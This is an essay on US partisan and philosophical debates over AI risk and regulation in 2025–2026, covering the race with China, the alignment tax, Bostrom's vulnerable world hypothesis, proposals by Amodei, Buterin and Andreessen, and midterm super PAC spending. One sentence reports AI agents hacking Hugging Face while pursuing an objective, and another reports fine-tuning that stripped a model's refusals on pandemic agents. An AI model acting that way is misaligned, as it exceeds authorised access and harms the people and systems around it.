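Some on the populist right compare AI to immigration. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) quotes Joe Allen, who has worked on Bannon's programme *War Room*, telling a right-wing audience that data centres incubate "algorithmic immigrants". Miller made a similar comparison, adding that AI systems could copy themselves into the billions. The analogy may help conservatives see why competition from machines could lower wages, but it doesn't help much in choosing a safety measure. American companies build these systems in the United States, so the government would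 have to control companies and data centres rather than a border.

### The race with China

Trump and many other Republicans oppose a slowdown because they think it would help China. For this argument to succeed, three things have to be true:

- China would carry on towards the most powerful AI if the United States slowed down.
- Whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage.
- Hurrying would not add so much danger that the winner lost too.

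Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones over products, but that doesn't prove that China's government would pursue superintelligence alone. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), an essay by the alignment research company AE Studio, gives some reason to doubt that it would. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said that AI must remain controllable, and a party that fears losing power has a strong motive to want that. AE Studio advises caution about such statements, though China experts it consulted believe that Xi is sincere. One commenter argued that China isn't racing at all. That is hard to verify, and American policy could change whether China races, since China has more reason to hurry if it believes the United States is trying to dominate it.

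A lead might last if AI could rapidly improve itself, because the country in front would pull further ahead. Otherwise rivals can catch up by hiring researchers, copying methods or stealing models. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. If China could steal an American system, building it faster would only give China a powerful system sooner. But a short lead could still matter in a war, so the argument has some force even if a lead wouldn't last.

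Speed leaves less time for testing, and an AI system that nobody controls would threaten Americans wherever it came from. Whether the race is worth that risk depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Give an American victory a value of 1, a loss of control a value of 0, and a Chinese victory a value of *v*, somewhere in between. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, but also raises the chance that everyone loses control from 5% to 15%. The expected values are:

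Racing: 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*)

Slowing down alone: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*)

With these numbers, racing is better if *v* is below about 0.67. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as good as an American one should race, while someone who thinks it would be 90% as good should slow down. The second premise therefore affects the third, because a temporary Chinese lead would do less damage than a permanent one. The numbers may also overstate the value of a unilateral slowdown, since Chinese developers could keep adding to the danger. If both countries slowed down and the United States kept its 80% chance, the value would be 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), which is higher than the value of racing for any *v*.

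Miller thinks such an agreement would be easy because neither country would be tempted to cheat once it understood that building superintelligence is suicide. But this works only if both are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a secret project would kill everyone and an 80% chance that it would bring world domination. If the government weighs the odds and counts extinction as zero, it will want to cheat whenever it values domination at more than 1.25 times the status quo (1 ÷ 0.8). If it thinks the chance of disaster is 90%, it will want to cheat only if it values domination at more than ten times the status quo.

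If governments are less certain, an agreement between them would need inspections or some other way to detect cheating. A commenter on AE Studio's essay pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and argued that strong Republican leaders could do the same on AI if the deal served American interests and included proper verification.

Bannon would deal with the problem by cutting China off from American technology. He told NPR that this would shut down China's AI, because "we give them everything", and that the United States could then take its time over regulation. This would work only if China depended on American technology that it could neither replace nor smuggle in. He would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. Of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions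 years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study that NPR cites. Expelling such researchers could send China the expertise Bannon wants to deny it.

### Alignment without slowing down

AE Studio's essay tries to reconcile AI safety with the race to develop AI. It argues that preventing an AI takeover is conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve the institutions and values they inherited. It also argues that alignment doesn't require slower progress. AE Studio wants a public–private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, along with light regulation.

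The company pitched these ideas to Republican lawmakers and their staff in the months before the 2024 election. It reports that they became much more interested once they understood how little developers know about the inner workings of their models, and that some then suggested increasing funding for the government's AI Safety Institute. These are the company's own impressions, and it acknowledges that it does the kind of research it wants the government to fund. Conservative language may not be why the lawmakers were won over, since it didn't help Castelo and Ward promote medical AI to conservatives.

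The essay's argument relies heavily on the size of the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up to make a system aligned. AE Studio expects a Republican government to reject any large alignment tax. It hopes researchers will find methods that make systems both safer and more capable, which would make the tax negative.

A comment on *Making a conservative case for alignment* disputes this, partly on logical grounds. Let *C* be the lowest cost of building any system with a given capability, and *A* the lowest cost of building an aligned system with the same capability. *C* counts aligned systems too, so *A* can't be lower than *C*, and the tax *A* − *C* can't be negative. The tax could be zero if the cheapest system happened to be aligned, which would be enough for AE Studio's purposes because developers would save nothing by neglecting safety.

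But the commenter also saw no basis for expecting a tax that low on the most dangerous systems. Some alignment research does improve products, as when training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it more useful. But present systems often behave badly because they aren't able to do better. A superintelligent system would certainly be able to behave well, and the problem would be making sure that it did. Research that solves the first problem may not solve the second. The commenter, who received no reply, concluded that a slowdown and serious regulation were very likely necessary, and that telling lawmakers otherwise would mislead them.

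The AI companies' calls for a slowdown in 2026 support the commenter's argument, because they would have less need to ask for one if safety work reliably made their products more competitive.

Another commenter worried that a Manhattan Project for safety could build more powerful AI instead, especially if the government chose a hawk to run it. This fear is reasonable because the original Manhattan Project was meant to build a weapon before an enemy did. A centrist who had been voting for conservatives said that to many on the right, "alignment" sounds like aligning AI with left-leaning companies instead of its users. AE Studio agreed that this was one of the main obstacles.

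### Values that may never converge

Some alignment researchers with conservative views object to what other researchers want AI to be aligned with. They object, for example, to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and had grown up closer together, and then act on the wishes they shared. Supporters generally expect many disagreements to disappear in the process.

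The conservative researchers think some disagreements are worth keeping. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of thought associated with the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, which holds that institutions should contain conflict without trying to eliminate it. They compare humanity to a parent. A curfew may hurt a child, but it shows that someone cares enough to set limits, and children who never hear "no" end up spoiled. They argue that an AI system that removed every frustration would also remove the limits that hold families and communities together.

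Suppose half a town wants the shops to close on Sundays and the other half wants them open. An AI system could predict the compromise both sides would accept after years of reflection and put it into effect. The conservative researchers would instead want the system to help the townspeople debate the question and then follow whatever rule they chose.

Critics replied that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require everyone to agree, because the system would act only on the wishes that people share. The researchers answered that solving people's conflicts for them might destroy something they value, even if the solution were good. Their answer would support laws that reserve certain decisions for judges, voters or parents, no matter how capable AI becomes.

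A more damaging criticism was that the researchers had given no reason to think traditional limits could survive advanced AI. Communities that dropped these limits to adopt AI faster would grow richer and more powerful, and the rest would have to follow or lose out. The researchers replied that they were describing a future worth aiming for and didn't yet claim to know how to reach it. They agreed that the present course would destroy the values they wanted to protect. If so, their vision probably depends on slowing AI development or strictly controlling AI. One critic noted that a single all-powerful AI could also enforce traditional limits, but few conservatives would want to live under one.

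### Humanity as the smaller country

A related argument applies ideas from the new right to competition between humans and machines. If a small country opens its markets to a much larger one, it becomes richer in the short term but may lose control of its own affairs. As companies run by AI grow more powerful, the whole human economy could end up in the small country's position. Protectionism would then make sense, even if it slowed growth. Governments could monitor how companies use AI to make decisions, and keep out companies that base their AI in places with weak rules.

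The argument also draws on the national conservative principle that a government should put its own citizens first. A fully automated country could be rich and powerful without benefiting any of its people. This weakens the argument about China, because the United States could win the race and still leave Americans worse off.

A third, less convincing part of the argument is that politics based on equality will fail because AI systems and enhanced humans will be far more intelligent than ordinary people. It builds on a contested claim that egalitarianism survives only because of a taboo on discussing differences in intelligence between groups. The prediction about AI doesn't depend on that claim, and people can have equal rights without equal abilities.

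The main objection in the comments was that protectionist countries would fall behind. One reader pointed to China under the Qing dynasty, which restricted trade and came to be dominated by much smaller industrial countries. With AI, the same thing might happen in months or years. The original argument had anticipated this objection. It claimed that the United States and China could together deter everyone else from deploying AI that seeks power if they trusted each other, so this case for putting the nation first depends on cooperation with the nation's main rival.

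Another reader asked why anyone should call these ideas right-wing when the label would only provoke people. A defender of the label replied that it helps readers notice a tradition they tend to overlook, but was willing to leave it out next time. Others doubted that right-wing parties would provide the redistribution that the theory required for people who lose their jobs to AI. They thought these parties were more likely to cut welfare and help big business.

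### Where the safety measures conflict

Conservatives who put national strength first have good reason to support some safety measures, such as export controls on chips and security audits that make models harder to steal. The same is true of alignment research, because an army can't rely on a system that disobeys orders. They could also accept the rules traditionalists want to protect children from AI companions, since these would do little to slow the training of new models.

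Conservatives who want the United States to develop advanced AI first are much less likely to agree on a pause or a ban. Miller's proposed ban would stop that development. Bannon's proposed regulator could divide them because it would slow American companies, though only after the government had cut China off. AE Studio's research programme would probably suit them better, but Miller rejects the idea that technical work can make superintelligence acceptable.

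A treaty would also divide Miller and Bannon. Miller's ban needs China's cooperation, but Bannon called for a "hard decouple" from China at NatCon, according to The Daily Signal. The United States could decouple and still sign a treaty, as it signed arms agreements with the Soviet Union while the two countries traded very little. But if it first tried to cripple Chinese AI, China might see a proposed ban as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. A government that wanted both decoupling and a treaty could offer to lift some restrictions on China in exchange for inspections.

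## Liberal and libertarian arguments about freedom, power and AI

Liberals in the philosophical sense want to limit anyone's power over anyone else, and AI makes that hard. To enforce a pause in AI development, a government needs inspectors, access to data centres and penalties large enough to deter some of the world's richest companies, and a later government could use those powers for other purposes. But a company, a criminal group or an uncontrolled AI system might gain more power than liberals would give a state if no government has such powers.

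### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists didn't know that a bomb would need materials that are so hard to produce.

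The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

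- States can't watch and stop people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Liberals would defend much of this, because they want limits on the police and don't want a government to decide what motives people may have.

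Ordinary policing would fail against a black ball because only a few attackers need to succeed. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Police would have to stop about 99.99% to keep the average loss below one city.

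Reducing the number of would-be killers would not help much either. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so Bostrom treats it as about equally likely that one attacker could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers would prevent the devastation of civilisation only if the full number would have caused it and half would not. The range of possible death tolls spans about four powers of ten, and halving is equivalent to 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk would fall by roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%.

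He describes a remedy called the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers can send police or a drone if the AI detects something suspicious. A country that refused to join, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger all the others, so a global authority would have to compel it.

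Surveillance of citizens would not restrain governments. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, each country would have a reason to strike first, though all would be safer if none did. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create this situation, and he thinks only strong global governance could reliably prevent such a war.

He doesn't claim that the world should adopt these measures. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and says other considerations could outweigh his argument. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A safer design might require several independent bodies to approve each use.

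### Where AI fits

AI could itself be a black ball, or it could help people make one. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that public debate focuses too much on AI systems that escape control. An obedient system could be just as dangerous if a doomsday cult used it to design a virus. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that extra training costing a few hundred dollars made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Alignment alone therefore can't solve the problem.

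AI also differs from glass and batteries in that few companies own enough chips to train the most capable models. A government could therefore restrict those companies without watching everyone else, which should matter to liberals. Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures of this kind. For example, a few closely monitored firms could supply synthetic DNA, so nobody else would need a machine to make it.

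Regulating a few companies is enough only while the dangerous capability is expensive. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and a government would have to monitor users to prevent misuse. A liberal who fears mass surveillance therefore has some reason to accept strict rules for a few companies early on.

### Could a global authority be the greater danger?

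*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online reply to Bostrom, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. In many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved their own people. To prevent every attack, a world government would have to stay in power, which would give it a motive to crush dissent and blame unpopular groups. If it chose the wrong technologies to suppress, no other country could correct the mistake.

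Opponents of research restrictions propose faster and freer research instead. More researchers would have a better chance of developing vaccines, protective equipment or ways to strengthen immunity in time to defend people against an engineered disease. Restrictions can also deter legitimate users more than dangerous ones. For example, a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would deter companies that supply nuclear power stations more than it would deter North Korea.

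The warning about a world government is persuasive. The case for speed is weaker, because it assumes that an antidote exists and that people can use it in time. If researchers would normally find one ten years after the weapon, doubling the pace of research would shorten the gap to five years, but it would not halve the time needed to build factories, vaccinate billions of people or pass laws. Nielsen also thinks, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), that there may be no practical defence against some "recipes for ruin".

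The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns about the downsides of relying on governance. If he is right, liberals would give up much freedom for little protection.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI might achieve if everything went right, including cures for most diseases and "a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights" (quoted by the journalist John Herrman in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse*, 2026).

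Amodei thought democracies would have to work for a good outcome, because AI improves propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats need. Within democracies, AI might make courts more impartial and help people get public services they are entitled to. In foreign policy, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would take the lead in AI by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from its adversaries. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

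The coalition is a liberal alternative to world government because its members would remain sovereign, but it might end up with similar power. Bostrom points out that a single dominant superpower could substitute for a global authority in preventing devastation. A coalition strong enough to stop every dangerous project would need limits on its own conduct too.

Amodei has since proposed some. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from 2026, says that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He favours these measures:

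- Independent experts would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Democracies would tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home or buy personal data in bulk for surveillance.
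- Anyone facing government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Anthropic had already supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Blocking unsafe models goes well beyond transparency and resembles licensing, since Amodei uses aviation regulation as his example. The essay does not call for a pause, but it says that more aggressive rules may become necessary. By September 2026, Amodei and other heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

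In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that if the United States races China to build AI as capable as humans, "the only winners will be machines". The coalition's lead would protect freedom only if its members could control what they built. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that expected this would have even more reason to race.

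Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and says he is arming a dangerous American president. Elections don't guarantee that a leader will respect anyone's rights. Amodei shares some of this concern. According to The Decoder, he fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people command a drone army, and he would consider a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties. Tegmark's objection is harder to answer, because laws that could restrain a president could not restrain an AI system that had escaped control.

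### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, particularly those that don't depend on a central authority. He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains helped small self-governing communities hold off larger powers.

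Several technologies could protect people from modern threats as the mountains protected the Swiss from invaders. Air filters and rapid vaccine development would make an engineered virus less deadly. Software mathematically proven to be free of certain errors would give hackers fewer ways in. People could use zero-knowledge proofs to show a website that they are adults without revealing who they are.

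This is the most attractive liberal answer to Bostrom, because an air filter removes a virus without anyone having to watch the person who released it. Bostrom also recommends better air filtration and disease monitoring, but he thinks such measures cover only some of the possible dangers. Nielsen argues that markets don't supply some kinds of safety and that market incentives are likely to work against others, so governments or donors would probably have to fund much of the work.

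Buterin prefers open models because closed ones concentrate power in a few companies. This preference is hard to reconcile with licensing rules that only a few large developers could satisfy. In his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he considered what else to do if superintelligence might arrive soon. His first choice was liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to have a way to pause. Chips for large-scale AI would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Governments could use this to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Each approval would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not shut down an enemy's data centres while sparing a friend's.

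Few proposals do as much to address liberal worries about a pause as this one, which would let officials stop everyone but not choose whom to stop. However, any of the three bodies could refuse to sign, and could gain a great deal of influence by threatening to do so. Existing chips without the mechanism would also keep working.

The main difficulty with d/acc is that attackers may be faster than defenders. A criminal can download an open model in hours, while fitting air filters in every school and office would take years. If Nielsen is right that some dangers have no practical defence, better defences will never be enough, and an uncontrolled superintelligent system would look for any remaining gap. Buterin implicitly concedes part of this, because his plan for a pause relies on central control of chips when decentralised defence falls short.

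Buterin also suggests that closer links between brains and computers could help people keep up with AI. Nielsen objects that enhanced people could misuse their new abilities. He also objects that the companies making the devices, or their regulators, could reshape how people think, which is a power no liberal should want either to have.

### Andreessen's case against regulation

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He set out the libertarian case in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He thinks that AI will greatly improve medicine and almost everything else that depends on intelligence, and that delaying it will therefore cause deaths. The manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented if nobody had held it back "a form of murder".

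He also expects large companies to profit from regulation. He compares the AI debate to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his view, many AI safety advocates are like the Baptists, while executives who ask for licensing are like the bootleggers and want the government to keep out start-ups. Steve Bannon makes much the same complaint from the populist right.

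Andreessen rejects licensing and a pause. He wants companies to build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and he wants open models to spread freely. He would deal with misuse through existing criminal law and by using AI for defence. His firm opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and would have let the state sue them. Even Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Technology investors have since spent heavily on elections.

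Some of the best evidence for the libertarian case comes from Amodei, who accepts Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated economy. He adds that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, unimportant ones can easily take up 95% of the effort while the list misses serious risks. A law is much harder to revise than a company's own list.

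The argument about lost lives depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that AI could prevent 5 million deaths a year and a safety rule would delay this by six months. The delay would lead to 2.5 million deaths. That is about 0.03% of the 8 billion people alive, so the rule would save more lives, on average, than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. On these numbers, Andreessen can reject the rule only if he thinks its effect on that risk is close to zero.

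The delay in cures may come from drug regulation rather than from testing AI models. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and he wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some trials once the simulations prove reliable. Someone who mainly wants cures sooner might gain more from that reform than from blocking safety tests on AI.

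Andreessen thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing, so it has no goals and will not want to kill anyone. This is the weakest part of his case, because a system can pursue an objective in harmful ways without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

Andreessen's better answer to Bostrom is that preventing all misuse of AI would take a world government in control of every computer, and that such a tyranny would leave no society worth protecting. This is true once powerful models are everywhere, but less true while only a few companies can train them. The free spread of open models, which Andreessen favours, would end that period.

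### Why people who value liberty disagree

Two people who both put liberty first can judge the same law differently. A regulator that can inspect AI developers and shut down their systems might reduce the chance that AI escapes control or that a company uses AI to seize power. But a future government might use the regulator to establish a lasting tyranny. If all three outcomes are equally bad, because each would end freedom for good, someone who puts liberty first should accept the regulator when it removes more risk than it adds.

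The figures below are invented, in percentage points. Each person expects the regulator to halve the risk of losing control.

| Person | Loss-of-control risk removed | Company-takeover risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks loss of control 20% likely | 10 | 0 | 3 | Accept |
| Thinks loss of control 1% likely | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Reject |
| Thinks loss of control 20% likely, but greatly distrusts governments | 10 | 0 | 15 | Reject |
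| Thinks loss of control 1% likely, but distrusts companies | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Accept |

The risk that officials will abuse an AI safety law depends on its details. Disclosure rules and liability give officials little new power, so even people who distrust governments may accept them. A power to license models is easier to abuse, though courts and fixed criteria can limit it. An expiry date would reduce the danger of an emergency pause, but only if the legislature let the pause expire.

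The same fears shape people's opinions of open models. These models appeal to people who mainly distrust governments and large companies, but not to people who mainly fear terrorists or losing control of AI.

Even under a benevolent AI ruler, liberals would want people to keep the power to argue, make mistakes and replace whoever governs them. Conservatives who object to AI resolving people's moral disagreements for them share this concern.

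The disagreement about probabilities may last a long time. Nielsen suspects that it comes partly from professional training, because physicists and chemists have seen how much destructive power can lie undiscovered in nature, while many economists have little sense of this. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover any route that people can already describe, and those who think they know one have good reason not to publish it.

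## How party leaders, donors and elections have affected the partisan divide

Most voters hear about AI risk from politicians, advertisements and the news, which gives party leaders a chance to influence what their supporters think. If supporters follow their leaders, the gap between the parties should widen once those leaders take sides. Leaders in both parties did so between the summer of 2025 and the congressional elections of November 2026, though Republicans often disagreed among themselves.

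### The fight over state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI*, explains that supporters had shortened the ban to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants, but Democrats and some Republicans still joined in opposing it. Many of them worried about overriding state laws on child safety and copyright. Republican governors objected too.

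Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. Four months later, Republican leaders in the House were considering adding a new version of the ban to the annual defence bill, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, promised to block it.

Congress has passed no such ban, so the Trump administration has tried other ways to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps:

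- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement. Under it, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

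The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this.

Technology companies say one national standard would be cheaper to follow than 50 different ones. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry trade group, argues that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

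Some Republicans oppose federal pre-emption of state AI laws because they want states to keep their powers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He opposes even a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Republican voters who looked to their party for guidance on pre-emption would have found that the president and many state officials disagreed.

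### Trump rejects guardrails, then signs an accord

In September 2026, after the heads of AI companies called for slower AI development, Trump gave his supporters a clearer signal. He called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes both remarks, along with Steve Bannon's complaint that companies had put "the nation and mankind in jeopardy".

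On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't contradict Trump's opposition to binding rules. But it implies that companies need someone to check their work, which is hard to reconcile with calling the warnings a conspiracy.

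A smaller share of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in AP-NORC's late September poll than in YouGov's poll four months earlier, so some may have followed Trump. But most still disagreed with him about the pace two weeks after he dismissed the warnings.

### AI or the White House?

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024. By February 17–23, 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%, a 29-point swing in the gap between the parties.

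The obvious explanation for the 29-point swing between the parties is that a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. On Pew's similar question about AI companies, the swing was only 13 points, which suggests that much of the larger swing came from how people felt about the government, not about AI. Trump's September statements can't have caused the 29-point swing, because they came seven months later.

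Democrats also had a reason beyond party loyalty to doubt the government as a regulator, since an administration that opposes binding rules and sues states over theirs is unlikely to regulate AI strictly. It is harder to see why the same record would make Republicans more confident, unless they trust Trump personally or think effective regulation means very little regulation.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, shows a similar change. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Those figures don't support its claim that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of companies like OpenAI.

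Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. TikTok and X are mainly social networks, so dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Anthropic makes products similar to OpenAI's, but its partisan gap was only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Democrats may therefore be judging companies partly by how close they seem to Trump. But they may also like Anthropic's support for regulation, and the poll had no earlier Anthropic score for comparison.

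Trump's return to office can't explain all of the change in Democrats' views. In Pew's series on concern about AI in daily life, most of the rise among Democrats came between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president. Democrats apparently grew more worried about AI first, then came to distrust the government's handling of it when the new administration took office.

### What the political groups wanted

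Four groups spent money on AI in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes their aims and backers:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna.
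- Public First wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.
- Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI-industry money "politically toxic" for candidates who accept it. Its backers include AI workers and teachers' unions.
- Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic strategists, also campaigns against candidates close to the industry. Gage thinks both it and Guardrails Alliance object less to the technology than to the people who control it.

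The two largest groups, Leading the Future and Public First, tried not to favor either party, and both have separate arms for each. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one founded Public First. During the primaries, the three candidates who had gained most from Leading the Future's spending were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

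Leading the Future also planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). An early one praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "American technology investment" (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Voters can't learn what their party thinks about AI from such an advertisement, although it can win a politician's gratitude.

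Democratic candidates did much more to link AI to party. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, according to a Politico investigation that ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) summarises. Another 387 attacked large technology companies directly. If party cues widen the gap over the next few years, these advertisements will probably have contributed more than the super PACs.

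### How much they spent

Published totals for the AI groups differ greatly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | For lighter rules | For stricter rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future and Public First only; the Public First figure is its own | At least $54M | More than $63M |
| Gage | Independent expenditures in federal filings, to November 6, by all AI-focused super PACs | $27.9M | $44.4M |
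| Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79M for both sides | |
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7M for both sides | |

An independent expenditure pays for a message that openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate. Federal filings of independent expenditures leave out state elections, such as the race for governor of Florida. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million in that race for the Republican winner, Byron Donalds. The filings also leave out salaries and general issue advertising, which a group may include in its own total. Stan (2026) takes the $79 million figure in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

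Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the federal authorities, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The larger figure was for the whole network.

Supporters of stricter rules spent about 60% more than the industry's side, according to Gage's figures. These figures are the best for comparing the two sides because the same filing rules apply to both. They are not final, since the groups' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were not due until December 3.

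### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI was in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

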